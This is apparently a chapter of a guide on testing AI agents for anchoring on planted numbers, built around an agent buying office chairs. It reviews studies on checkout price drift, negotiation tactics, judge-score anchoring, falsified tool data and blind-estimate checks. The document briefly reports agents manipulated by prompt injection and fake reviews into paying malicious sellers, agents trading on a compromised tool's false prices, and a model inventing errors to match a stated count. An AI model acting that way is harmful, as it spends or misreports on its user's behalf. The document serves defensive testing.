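Checkout is an agent's last chance to notice a wrong price. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested this with WebDecept, a tool that alters pages in a simulated shop. In the "price drift" condition, the total at checkout doesn't match the prices of the items; in their example, it is 120% of the original amount. At that rate, an agent buying 200 chairs at $150 each would see a total of $36,000 instead of $30,000.

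Shi and colleagues used two safety prompts. One was a short warning that websites might not be trustworthy. The other told the agent to check that the total equalled the item prices plus shipping and taxes, minus discounts, and to stop if it didn't. Even with this rule, GPT-5.1 consistently missed the wrong totals and went on to checkout.

The inflated total is a false number, but this isn't anchoring either. The agent had the correct item prices in front of it and didn't need to estimate anything. It only had to add them up and compare the result with the total. An agent could resist every planted market price and still fail this test, so the tester should include it separately. (A program outside the model can also recompute the total before any payment.)

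Ordinary success rates can hide the failure. The simulated shop is part of VisualWebArena, a set of test websites whose automated evaluator counts the task as complete if the agent buys the right product, even at the inflated total. Shi and colleagues count that purchase as unsafe in a separate measure. With the short warning, GPT-5.1 had the highest completion rate of the tested models in the price drift condition, at 59%. The tester should therefore record the amount paid as well as whether the order contains the right chairs.

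### High opening offers

In a negotiation, the seller can choose a new number in every message. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over 161 items from a dataset of online classified ads. Two copies of the same model played the seller and the buyer, each with its own target price and a randomly chosen personality. They negotiated over each item twice in each of three conditions, with a limit of 20 turns.

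In the baseline condition, neither side had instructions about opening offers. In the second, the seller had instructions to start above its target price, with no number specified. In the third, the seller used the same tactic, but the buyer knew about it.

Takenami and colleagues scored each agreed price by how far it was above an assumed minimum for the seller:

seller's score = (agreed price − minimum) / (seller's target − minimum).

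The minimum is 30% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's target. GPT-4o's average baseline score of 0.61 therefore corresponds to an agreed price 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.61 = 73% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. The table gives the average scores converted in this way.

| Model on both sides | Baseline | High opening offer | High opening offer, buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
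| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The tactic worked for all four models. Informing the buyer removed only about a sixth of the effect for GPT-4o and about half for Qwen2.5. If the buyer wants to pay $140 per chair and the seller wants $180, GPT-4o's averages correspond to prices of about $169 without the high opening offer, $179 with it, and $178 with it when the buyer is informed. On 200 chairs, the high opening offer would cost the company about $2,070, and informing the buyer would save about $340 of that.

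Individual results varied widely, partly because the buyer's and seller's target prices were sometimes very close. In one negotiation over a stool, the seller wanted $15 and the buyer wanted $13, so a difference of one dollar had a large effect on the score. A tester should report the results in dollars as well as scores.

Takenami and colleagues interpret the higher prices as anchoring, but part of the increase could be ordinary bargaining. Even an exaggerated opening offer is relevant information because it hints at what the seller will accept. The price can also rise without any change in what the buyer thinks the item is worth. Suppose the buyer opens at $120 and the two sides always settle at the midpoint of their opening offers. They agree on $150 if the seller opens at $180, and on $170 if the seller opens at $220. The instruction may also have made the selling model bargain harder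 in later messages.

To separate these explanations, the tester can replace the selling model with a program that opens at $180 in half of the runs and at $230 in the other half. The program then always offers $175, $170 and $165, and accepts any counteroffer of at least $150. The tester also copies the conversation before and after the opening offer, asks the agent in each copy for a fair price, and discards the copies so that the answers don't affect the negotiation. If the agent's estimate rises more after $230 than after $180, the opening offer has changed its judgement of value. If only the agreed price is higher after $230, the agent may be bargaining badly. A drop from $230 to $175 also looks like a generous concession, so the tester should try other sequences of offers.

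The tester should also report how many negotiations end without a deal. An agent that refuses to continue after an absurd opening offer may protect its user, but an average of agreed prices would not include that negotiation.

Takenami and colleagues also used two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, as buyers and found them less susceptible to high opening offers. They suggest that longer reasoning weakens anchoring, which seems to conflict with the result of *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in both their training and the length of their reasoning, so either could explain the lower susceptibility. The buyers' personalities were not significantly related to susceptibility, which fits Bose's finding that a sceptical personality gave little protection.

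### Several sellers at once

An agent that negotiates with many sellers may also stop looking too soon. In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market, 100 buying agents dealt with 300 selling agents. According to Sumsub (2025), the buyers consistently accepted the first good-enough offer instead of comparing offers more thoroughly. The buyers could also be manipulated with fake reviews, appeals to authority and prompt injection. Some models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to malicious sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the manipulation.

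The payments to malicious sellers are weak evidence about planted numbers, since some of the attacks contained instructions and others relied on false claims in words. The preference for the first offer is more relevant to a test of prices, because it can look like anchoring. If a $165 offer for a chair arrives first and the agent accepts it before seeing one for $150, the company pays $3,000 more for 200 chairs, even if the $165 didn't change the agent's estimate of a fair price. The tester can check for this by changing the order of the same offers, and by comparing runs where the agent must wait for all of them with runs where it can accept one immediately.

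## Testing an agent that scores, reviews or sets prices

The company that buys the chairs might also use an agent to score suppliers' written proposals from 0 to 5 and consider only those that score at least 4.0. In the shopping test, the tester could offer the same chair at two prices and measure a wrong choice in dollars. But a proposal usually has no single correct score, and two careful people could reasonably give it 3.8 and 4.3.

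The tester can compare the agent's average scores for the same proposal with and without the planted number. To judge which average is better, the tester also needs outside evidence, such as scores from several people who read only the proposal.

As with prices, a small shift matters most near the threshold. If the company instead picks the best three of 20 proposals, lowering every score by 0.2 doesn't change which three it picks, but raising one supplier's score by 0.2 could move another out of the top three. The tester should therefore report changes in acceptance and rank as well as score.

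The file may also contain a score from an earlier round, another reviewer or the supplier itself. This number has the same scale and format as the agent's answer, and *Don't Look at the Numbers* found that embedded numbers had the strongest effect when they looked like a score. Some movement towards an earlier score can be reasonable, as with a market price, because a proposal that an honest reviewer rated 2.5 is probably weaker than one rated 4.5.

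### Earlier scores

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how an earlier score affects eight models that grade text. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of decent but not outstanding quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Each model scored every text from 0 to 5 in three conditions:

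1. The model saw no information about earlier attempts.
2. A note described the text as a revision.
3. The note also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text and always below the acceptance threshold of 4.0. Nothing in the models' input showed that it was random. Each model scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score.

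The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

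Scores fell by a statistically significant amount for seven models, all except Llama-3.1-8B. The changes in acceptance for the last two models could be due to chance. The effect on Claude varied a lot between texts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from −1.139 to −0.245. Gemma's average score fell much less than Llama-3.2-3B's, but its acceptance rate fell more, so a tester needs both columns.

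Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. Temperature made no clear difference. In cases where a model's average without the note was between 3.0 and 4.5, the score still fell by 0.23 on average, so the effect was not limited to scores close to 5, which have more room to fall than to rise.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories, which this time gave a right answer to compare against. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors with no note, 23.0% with the revision note, and only 11.3% when the note included the old label. For the other 219 messages, the experimenters invented a wrong earlier label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. This test used labels rather than numbers,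 but the shift clearly made the judgements worse.

### Separating the number from the text around it

Besides the difference in score, the third condition includes an attempt number, and "attempt 4" suggests that the text has already failed three times. Any earlier score below 4.0 also implies a rejection. The drop could therefore come from the score itself, the apparent history of failure, or both.

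If the models were anchoring on the number, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this for GPT-4.1 on two of the texts. On a piece of creative writing, the note cut the probability that the score began with a 5 from 93% to almost zero, with practically no difference between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. On a summary, the new score rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score, an anchoring index of 0.27. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have used the earlier score's value on the summary but reacted mostly to the note's presence on the creative writing. Two texts are too few to tell which is more common.

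A warning also had mixed results with the summary. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers, the value of the earlier score no longer affected the new one, but the note still lowered the new score by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. A tester who compared only high and low earlier scores would miss this drop and conclude that the warning had worked.

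Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that separating these effects would require a matched template with an irrelevant number. For the supplier proposals, the tester could write a note that describes the proposal as a revision on its second attempt, and change only the last line between versions. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

| Last line of the note | Average score |
|---|---|
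| (No note at all) | 4.2 |
| Earlier score: not recorded | 4.0 |
| Form version: 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Form version: 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Earlier score: 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Earlier score: 4.5 | 4.1 |

The anchoring index for the earlier score is (4.1 − 3.6) / (4.5 − 2.0) = 0.20. It is 0 for the form version, which is irrelevant. The note lowers the score by 0.2 even without a number, and an earlier score of 2.0 lowers it by another 0.4. If you compared only the first and fifth rows, you would attribute the whole drop of 0.6 to the number.

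The test should include high earlier scores, because a supplier would want to plant one and Kapetanovic and colleagues used only low ones. The tester should choose proposals of middling quality, so that the scores have room to rise. The tester could also move the line from the note into the proposal itself, where a supplier might write that another reviewer had given it a 4.5.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated a single element in this way in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, though with decisions instead of scores. They gave models 65 refund, warranty and claim requests, each with a written policy and three very similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28.2 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 11.0 for Claude Sonnet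 5.5. They detected no such effect for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

This suggests that earlier verdicts may influence the largest current models less than the older models that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. But Yao and colleagues had selected requests that were hard for DeepSeek to decide, and these may have been easier for the larger models. An average near zero can also result from shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. With one set of past cases, "approve" labels raised Opus 5.5's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

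The facts of past cases affected the models' decisions even after Yao and colleagues removed the earlier decisions. All six Claude and GPT models approved a request less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial, by 13 to 41 percentage points. This may be because a borderline request looks weak beside a strong one. So even after a tester deletes earlier scores from a file, the rest of the file may still influence the agent.

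### A stated number of errors

Some reviewing agents count things, such as mistakes in a document or missing items in an application. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested whether stating a count in the prompt changes how many errors a model reports. Six models looked for errors in 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. One of several prompts gave a count two above the annotator's, and another gave a count two below it.

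The two stated counts differed by four. The number of errors reported differed by 3.74 for GPT-4o, 3.61 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.28 for GPT-5.4, which gives anchoring indices of 0.82 to 0.94. The difference was only 0.21 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or indices of about 0.05 and 0.04. But the Gemini models reported too few errors under every prompt, so Yang could not tell whether the stated count had little effect on them or they tended to list very few errors anyway.

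A model may invent errors to reach a high count given in the prompt. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt gave a count of six, it listed six, but only one was real. A low count can make a model list fewer errors. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors when the prompt gave no count and two when the prompt gave a count of two.

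These indices are among the highest in any experiment on language models, but they may not measure anchoring. The user's request stated the count as a fact and asked the model to find all the errors. A model that lists exactly six may be trying to follow the request, and Yang notes that the design can't separate this from anchoring. A test of planted numbers should instead put the count in the document under review, for example in a statement that the supplier's editor found two errors.

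To tell whether an agent has reviewed a document properly, the tester should compare the errors on its list with the actual errors, not just check the total. In a follow-up with 83 passages, Yang gave the models the correct count. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement with the annotator's count improved by 0.22 on average, but a measure of whether they had made the right corrections improved by only 0.04.

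### Suggested prices

In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt, and collected over 350,000 answers. The product description included a unit cost of $12 and a price range of $40 to $95 for comparable shirts. Without a suggestion, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT recommended $56.97.

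In the main test, the prompt also contained a price suggested by one of seven sources, including an intern, a manager, the consulting firm McKinsey and an unnamed "previous analysis". The table shows the average change over all sources. The figures in brackets are one-sided shifts, as fractions of the distance to the suggested price.

| Suggested to Claude | Change | Suggested to GPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
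| $10 | −$0.91 (0.02) | $10 | −$5.26 (0.11) |
| $30 | −$4.35 (0.13) | $26 | −$8.30 (0.27) |
| $52 | −$5.38 (0.46) | $47 | −$4.51 (0.45) |
| $78 | +$6.41 (0.45) | $70 | +$11.42 (0.88) |
| $100 | +$5.40 (0.15) | $90 | +$17.76 (0.54) |
| $160 | +$5.20 (0.05) | $160 | +$12.74 (0.12) |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 (0.00) | $1,000 | +$5.55 (0.01) |

Both models gave less weight to suggested prices that fit the description poorly. But a plausible suggestion of $90 raised GPT's average price by 31%, and one of $78 raised Claude's by 10%. A test that used only $1,000 would have missed nearly all of the effect on Claude.

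The source mattered more to Claude than to GPT. A suggestion of $52 lowered Claude's average by $2.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.92 when it came from McKinsey. A suggestion of $70 raised GPT's average by about $11 or $12, regardless of the source. The results for a "previous analysis" may be the most informative about planted numbers, because anyone who can add a line to a file can refer to such an analysis. A suggestion of $78 from that source raised Claude's average by $8.53, about as much as one from McKinsey did.

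Cohen and Hage-Youssef then suggested the price after the model had answered, and asked whether it was sure. Claude switched to exactly $78 in 97.5% of conversations, compared with 14.8% when the suggestion came first. GPT switched to $70 in 32.1%, compared with 7.0%. After up to five challenges, Claude had adopted even the $160 price in 83.4% of conversations, while GPT never did. An agent can therefore make its first estimate independently of a number and later replace the estimate with that number. But the follow-up question pressured the model as well as repeating the price, so the effect of the number alone isn't clear. To separate the two effects, a tester could ask the question without a price in some runs, and in others have a tool return the price without the question.

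Making the product description vaguer, or leaving out some financial details, changed the shifts only modestly. These changes may not have made the models much less certain, since the standard deviation of Claude's unprompted prices rose only from $4.72 to $4.99 or $5.22, and GPT's fell slightly. The result therefore may not contradict the evidence that uncertain estimates move more.

These results all concern one T-shirt, and the suggestions came from the user rather than a web page. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) describes a smaller test with the launch price of a smartwatch. The anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, based on 20 runs with a high number and 20 with a low one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave the same price every time. That is weak evidence of resistance to anchoring, because the test covered only one product and the models may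 be less certain about others.

Price-setting agents can also react to words with no number in them. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated markets in which agents set prices for competing firms. They gave one agent a sentence about weakening demand that contained no figures, although demand was fixed. On a profit scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level, the market average with GPT-4o agents fell from 0.61 to −1.88. In a separate control with three small models, neutral sentences in the same place had no significant effect individually, so the extra text alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

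A planted figure will often come with commentary of this kind. If a page states that prices are collapsing and the average chair now costs $110, the tester should also try the commentary without the $110, and the $110 in a neutral sentence. The tester should script the rivals' prices in advance so that they don't react to the agent's. In Lee and Park's two-firm markets, the other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as far as the targeted agent's, so later rounds combine the effect of the text with the firms' reactions to each other.

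### Reviews with several rounds

Some agents revise an assessment over several rounds, using tool results or a check of their own work as feedback. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first round of feedback corrected 46% of biased assessments. The second round corrected 13% of those that remained, and the third corrected 7% of the rest. At these rates, about 44% of the biased assessments remain after three rounds.

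They did not measure shifts towards planted numbers, so the percentages may differ for scores. The tester should save the score after every round, not just the last. If a planted number raises the first score from 3.8 to 4.3 and the final score is 4.2, the later rounds have removed only a fifth of the shift.

### Falsified prices and risk scores

Trading, lending and security agents often get their most important numbers from tools. Tests that falsify only such a number are hard to find. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It ran trading agents on a month of historical US stock data, starting with $5,000. In one scenario, a compromised tool returned false prices for three days. On the first day it reported that Microsoft had fallen to $200 and Apple to $100, drops of about 60%, and the agent bought shares in both. On the second day it reported $520.54 and $258.45, and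 the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent wrongly believed it still held nine Apple shares.

The agent clearly acted on the false prices, but this was one scenario, and the tool also returned false social media posts. Buying after a 60% drop may also be reasonable if the price is real. The scenario is therefore better evidence that the agent failed to verify a price than that it gave the price too much weight.

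In a separate test, Yan and colleagues falsified what the agents read about their own holdings. One agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, always read that it owned a certain stock. It kept selling shares it didn't have and lost 61%, compared with a gain of 0.9% in the normal run. Another agent always read that it owned none of a stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8%, but it had taken on much more risk. Profit can make a deceived agent look successful, so a tester should compare the orders it places with and without the false number.

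Most other attacks on trading agents change words. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes studies with altered headlines, invented news and correct figures presented differently. Trading agents may not be well equipped to handle false figures. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic trading schemes and found none that both recorded where data came from and checked it against other sources.

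*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested models that decide whether to close a security alert or pass it to an analyst. The models dismissed more real attacks when text that an attacker could write contained a cover story, but the tests did not change the risk score. In the design that Canale recommends, alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to an analyst. An attacker who could lower a score from 0.92 to 0.85 would therefore give the model a chance to close the alert, even if the score had no effect on the model's own decision. No published test of a lending agent seems to change only the credit score.

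A company can run such a test on its own agent. The chair buyer rejects suppliers with a risk score above 60, so the tester could use scores of 20 and 50, which both pass. The agent reads the same accounts and delivery records each time and estimates the probability that the supplier will fail to deliver. If the estimate is 4% with a score of 20 and 10% with a score of 50, each point of risk score adds an average of 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. The ordinary anchoring index would be misleading here because risk scores and probabilities are on different scales. Repeating the test with 20 and 50 as file numbers instead of risk scores would show whether the agent reacts to the digits themselves.

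The tester should also include a case where the score contradicts the records, such as a risk score of 20 for a supplier with heavy losses and many late deliveries. The tester should then check the log to see whether the agent noticed the conflict and whether it still approved the supplier.

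## Getting an estimate before the agent sees the number

If a planted number shifts an agent's estimates, the developer can have a model make an estimate before it reads the page. The number can't influence this blind estimate, so the developer can check the agent's later estimate against it.

### The procedure

For the office chairs, the procedure has four steps:

1. A program starts a fresh model call with no earlier conversation, no saved notes and no tools. It describes the chair by its material, dimensions, adjustments, warranty, order size and date. It asks for a fair price and for a range that should contain the true price nine times out of ten. Suppose the answer is $150, with a range of $130 to $175.
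2. The program saves the answer outside the agent's context, where nothing the agent reads later can change it.
3. The agent reads the seller's page and the other evidence as usual, then gives its own estimate, say $190.
4. The program compares the two estimates and applies a rule that the developer fixed beforehand.

Here the gap is (190 − 150) / 150 = 27%. If the rule allows 10%, the agent's estimate must be between $135 and $165, so $190 fails. The program then either keeps the $150 or asks a person. If it keeps the $150, the agent's ceiling is $165 instead of $209.

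Setting the rule beforehand matters because a model that has read the planted number may accept it as a good reason for the gap. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's pricing test, Claude usually switched from its first answer to a price suggested afterwards. An agent that could revise the saved $150 might do the same.

The tolerance has to allow for ordinary variation. If single estimates vary with a standard deviation of $10, one blind estimate and one later estimate will differ by more than $15 about 29% of the time, even with no planted number. Comparing averages of five separate calls of each kind reduces that rate to about 2%.

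A seller can still gain from a shift within the tolerance. An estimate of $165 passes the check and gives a ceiling of $181.50, which could cost the company up to $3,300 more on 200 chairs. The developer can prevent this by calculating the ceiling from the lower of the two estimates, but a rival could still plant a low number to make the agent refuse a fair offer.

### Withholding a number and telling the model to ignore it

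In a blind call, the model makes its estimate without seeing the seller's figures. Showing the agent everything and telling it to ignore those figures would take less compute, but the model would then have to work out what it would have answered without them while they were still an input to every token it wrote.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared the two approaches in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1. It tested for race and gender bias and for sycophancy, which here means siding with the user. It did not test for anchoring or any other effect of numbers.

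For race and gender, they wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a blind version that mentioned neither. They measured each answer as the log-odds of "yes" and calculated how far the answers to the eight versions were from the answer to the blind one. A distance of 1.34, for example, would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%.

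| Instruction with the full version | Distance from blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers. In the last row, the model only had to answer from the redacted text already in the conversation, but the original was still in its context. Log-odds can exaggerate the practical effect, since a move from 99.9% to 99.99% counts as a change of 2.3 but rarely changes a decision.

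The instructions did help by another measure, partly reducing the models' systematic preferences for particular groups. After the rewriting, no significant preference remained. But answers can treat all groups alike and still be far from the blind ones, just as an anchoring index can be 0 when high and low numbers shift estimates by the same amount in the same direction. A developer who tests an "ignore" instruction should therefore compare the results with blind estimates as well as with each other.

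Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these prompts, but a third of them still contained gendered pronouns. Some prompts left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

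In a further test, the experimenters themselves gave both models the answer to a correctly redacted prompt. The models usually adopted it. Their final answers were closer to the blind answers than they were with no intervention, and no significant race or gender bias remained.

The sycophancy test used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. The model read both sides' accounts, and the test changed only the label saying which side was the user's. Changing the label moved the log-odds by 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side, by 5.94. When GPT-4.1 had a blind answer available, it followed that answer 83% of the time if the answer favoured the user and 76% if it didn't, so some sycophancy remained. Both tests are a good reason to have a program, not the model, write a buying agent's blind prompt and enforce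 the rule.

Lou and Sun tested four instructions meant to reduce anchoring in GPT-4 and GPT-4o: reason step by step, state general principles first, ignore the prediction, and reflect on a first answer. They used the twelve forecasting questions whose high and low hints were other people's predictions. Calculated from their published differences, the average anchoring index for GPT-4o was 0.78 without any of these instructions and 0.80 to 0.89 with one, while for GPT-4 it was 0.88 without and 0.87 to 0.92 with one. On one question, the high and low predictions were 8 apart, and each model's average answers after seeing them were also exactly 8 apart, even with the instruction to ignore the prediction.

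Using someone's prediction may be reasonable, but not after an instruction to ignore it, so these results show a clear failure to follow the instruction. Describing the prediction as an expert's may have contributed.

Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 both predictions. When one was above its original answer and the other below, its new answer stayed very close to the original. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that averaged the two predictions could do the same. For the temperature in Ottawa, the predictions were 60°F and 76°F, and the original answer was their average, 68°F. When both predictions were on the same side, the answer still moved, so this remedy wouldn't stop a seller who plants only high numbers.

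Models also have trouble setting aside what they learned in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast events using only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. The instruction removed only 48% of the difference in performance between the two groups. The remaining difference was larger for reasoning models, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no visible use of later information. An agent can therefore be influenced by the planted price without mentioning it in its reasoning.

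Newer models may follow an "ignore" instruction better than GPT-4 did. In an experiment by Jhang, models learned how an everyday situation had turned out and then estimated how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates averaged about 46 percentage points above the ones it made without knowing the outcome. When it was told to set the outcome aside, they averaged 2.3 points below. Some of that improvement may come from making the question clearer, and an average near zero can hide errors in opposite directions. Still, GPT-4's results don't show that an "ignore" instruction never helps, so it's worth testing one on the deployed model, though a blind call doesn't depend on how well the model follows it.

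### Longer reasoning and restating the numbers

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, by Kraishan, tests whether more reasoning makes a model less biased. In 12,350 calls, seven models answered 30 questions about business decisions, including five questions that tested anchoring. The models that could reason at length were limited to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens. All models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale, and the anchor shifted their answers by an average of 16% of the scale.

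More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Across all six biases tested, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than similar models without reasoning, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .157). However, the models often reasoned much less than the limits allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 at the highest limit. We therefore can't conclude much from these results about an agent that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens.

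Huang and colleagues and Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models, but the models they compared also differed in other ways. Kraishan could turn reasoning on and off in the same model for Claude and GPT-5.1, which is better evidence about reasoning itself. The type of question may also matter, because reasoning should help when the model can calculate or recall the answer, and there may have been little to calculate in the business questions.

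A simpler remedy is to have the model restate every number in the prompt before it answers. In Kraishan's test this reduced anchoring on all five questions, but with so few questions the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057). Even if the benefit is real, it is small, averaging 1.5% of the scale, or about a tenth of the shift.

### Five estimates in one answer

Another remedy that takes little extra compute is to ask the model for several estimates at once. For the chair, it might give $130, $145, $150, $165 and $190, with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The program then takes the weighted average, $153.50.

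Jhang tested this on 50 factual questions. The high number was 1.5 times the true value, and the low number was the true value divided by 1.5. Each number came either from a "reliable reference source" or from a random-number generator, in which case the model was also asked whether the answer was higher or lower. The table gives the average logarithmic anchoring index when the model gave one estimate and when it gave five.

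| Model | Random number, one estimate | Random number, five estimates | Reliable source, one estimate | Reliable source, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.030 | −0.025 | 0.429 | 0.485 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.019 | −0.038 | 0.490 | 0.564 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.042 | 0.080 | 0.221 | 0.241 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.034 | −0.013 | 0.009 | 0.158 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 0.197 | −0.017 | 0.281 |
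| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.338 | −0.371 | 0.598 |

With random numbers, five estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.039 to 0.197. Either change could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change is −1.99 to +0.77 for Qwen3-8B and −0.79 to +1.10 for gpt-oss-120b.

Random numbers had almost no anchoring effect on GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5, so there was little for the five estimates to remove. This may be partly because the models knew many of the answers. In a small preliminary test without an anchor, GPT-6.1 was right in 80% of cases, Sonnet in 70% and Qwen in 15%.

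Their indices for a supposedly reliable source were much higher, at 0.43 and 0.49. With an index of 0.49, doubling the cited number raises the estimate by about 40%. Five estimates did not lower these indices, and GPT-6.1's rose slightly. Giving weight to such a source may not be a bias, but the remedy would not protect an agent from a price with an invented source.

The two Gemini rows come from the same model at two levels of reasoning effort. With one estimate, the index for the reliable source was lower at high effort, which would support the earlier reports about reasoning models. The intervals overlap, though, and the difference is smaller with five estimates.

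Averaging five estimates from one call does not remove the planted number's effect. The model writes the estimates one after another, so each depends on the planted number and any estimates before it, unlike guesses made separately by five people. If the number raises every estimate by $40, it also raises the average by $40.

Even without a planted number, the estimates share errors. If five estimates each have a standard deviation of $10 and are independent, their average has a standard deviation of $4.47. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the average has a standard deviation of $9.17, only slightly better than a single estimate.

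Asking for weights can also make the answers worse. On probability problems with exact solutions, Jhang found an average error of 5.05 percentage points when four models each gave one direct answer. The error was 7.75 points when they listed several candidate answers, and 10.51 when they also had to give weights.

### Why different models help

Separate calls that don't see the planted number can't be influenced by it, but calls to the same model can still share its mistakes, which averaging more calls won't remove.

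Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the benefit of combining different models with a formula for the squared error of an average:

error of the average = average error of the individual estimates − average squared distance of the estimates from their own average.

Suppose the true price is $150. Three similar models estimate $160, $165 and $170. Their average squared error is 241.7 and the variance of their estimates is 16.7, so the squared error of their average, $165, is 241.7 − 16.7 = 225. Three more varied models estimate $135, $155 and $175. They are less accurate individually, with an average squared error of 291.7, but the variance of their estimates is 266.7. The squared error of their average, $155, is only 25, because their errors partly cancel out.

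Aitchison and colleagues tested this with 113 yes-or-no forecasting questions and five models, looking for the best mix of five forecasts per question. The best mix had two forecasts from a specially trained version of gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but replacing it lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar.

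Adding more models doesn't always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that a combination of all 20 models did worse than the best single model in a contest to rank new ventures. Weak models can add more error than their differences from the other models cancel out. A developer should therefore choose models by comparing their combined blind estimates with known prices.

### Products the model doesn't know

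A blind estimate may be little more than a guess for new or custom products, so the check is weakest for the products where a planted number is likely to have the most effect.

The developer can measure the error in blind estimates using products the company has already bought. Suppose the error for ordinary chairs has a standard deviation of 8%, and the agent's later estimates are close to the true price when the page contains no planted number. A 10% tolerance would then raise a false alarm in about 21% of purchases from such pages. If the standard deviation for custom desks is 30%, the false alarm rate is about 74%.

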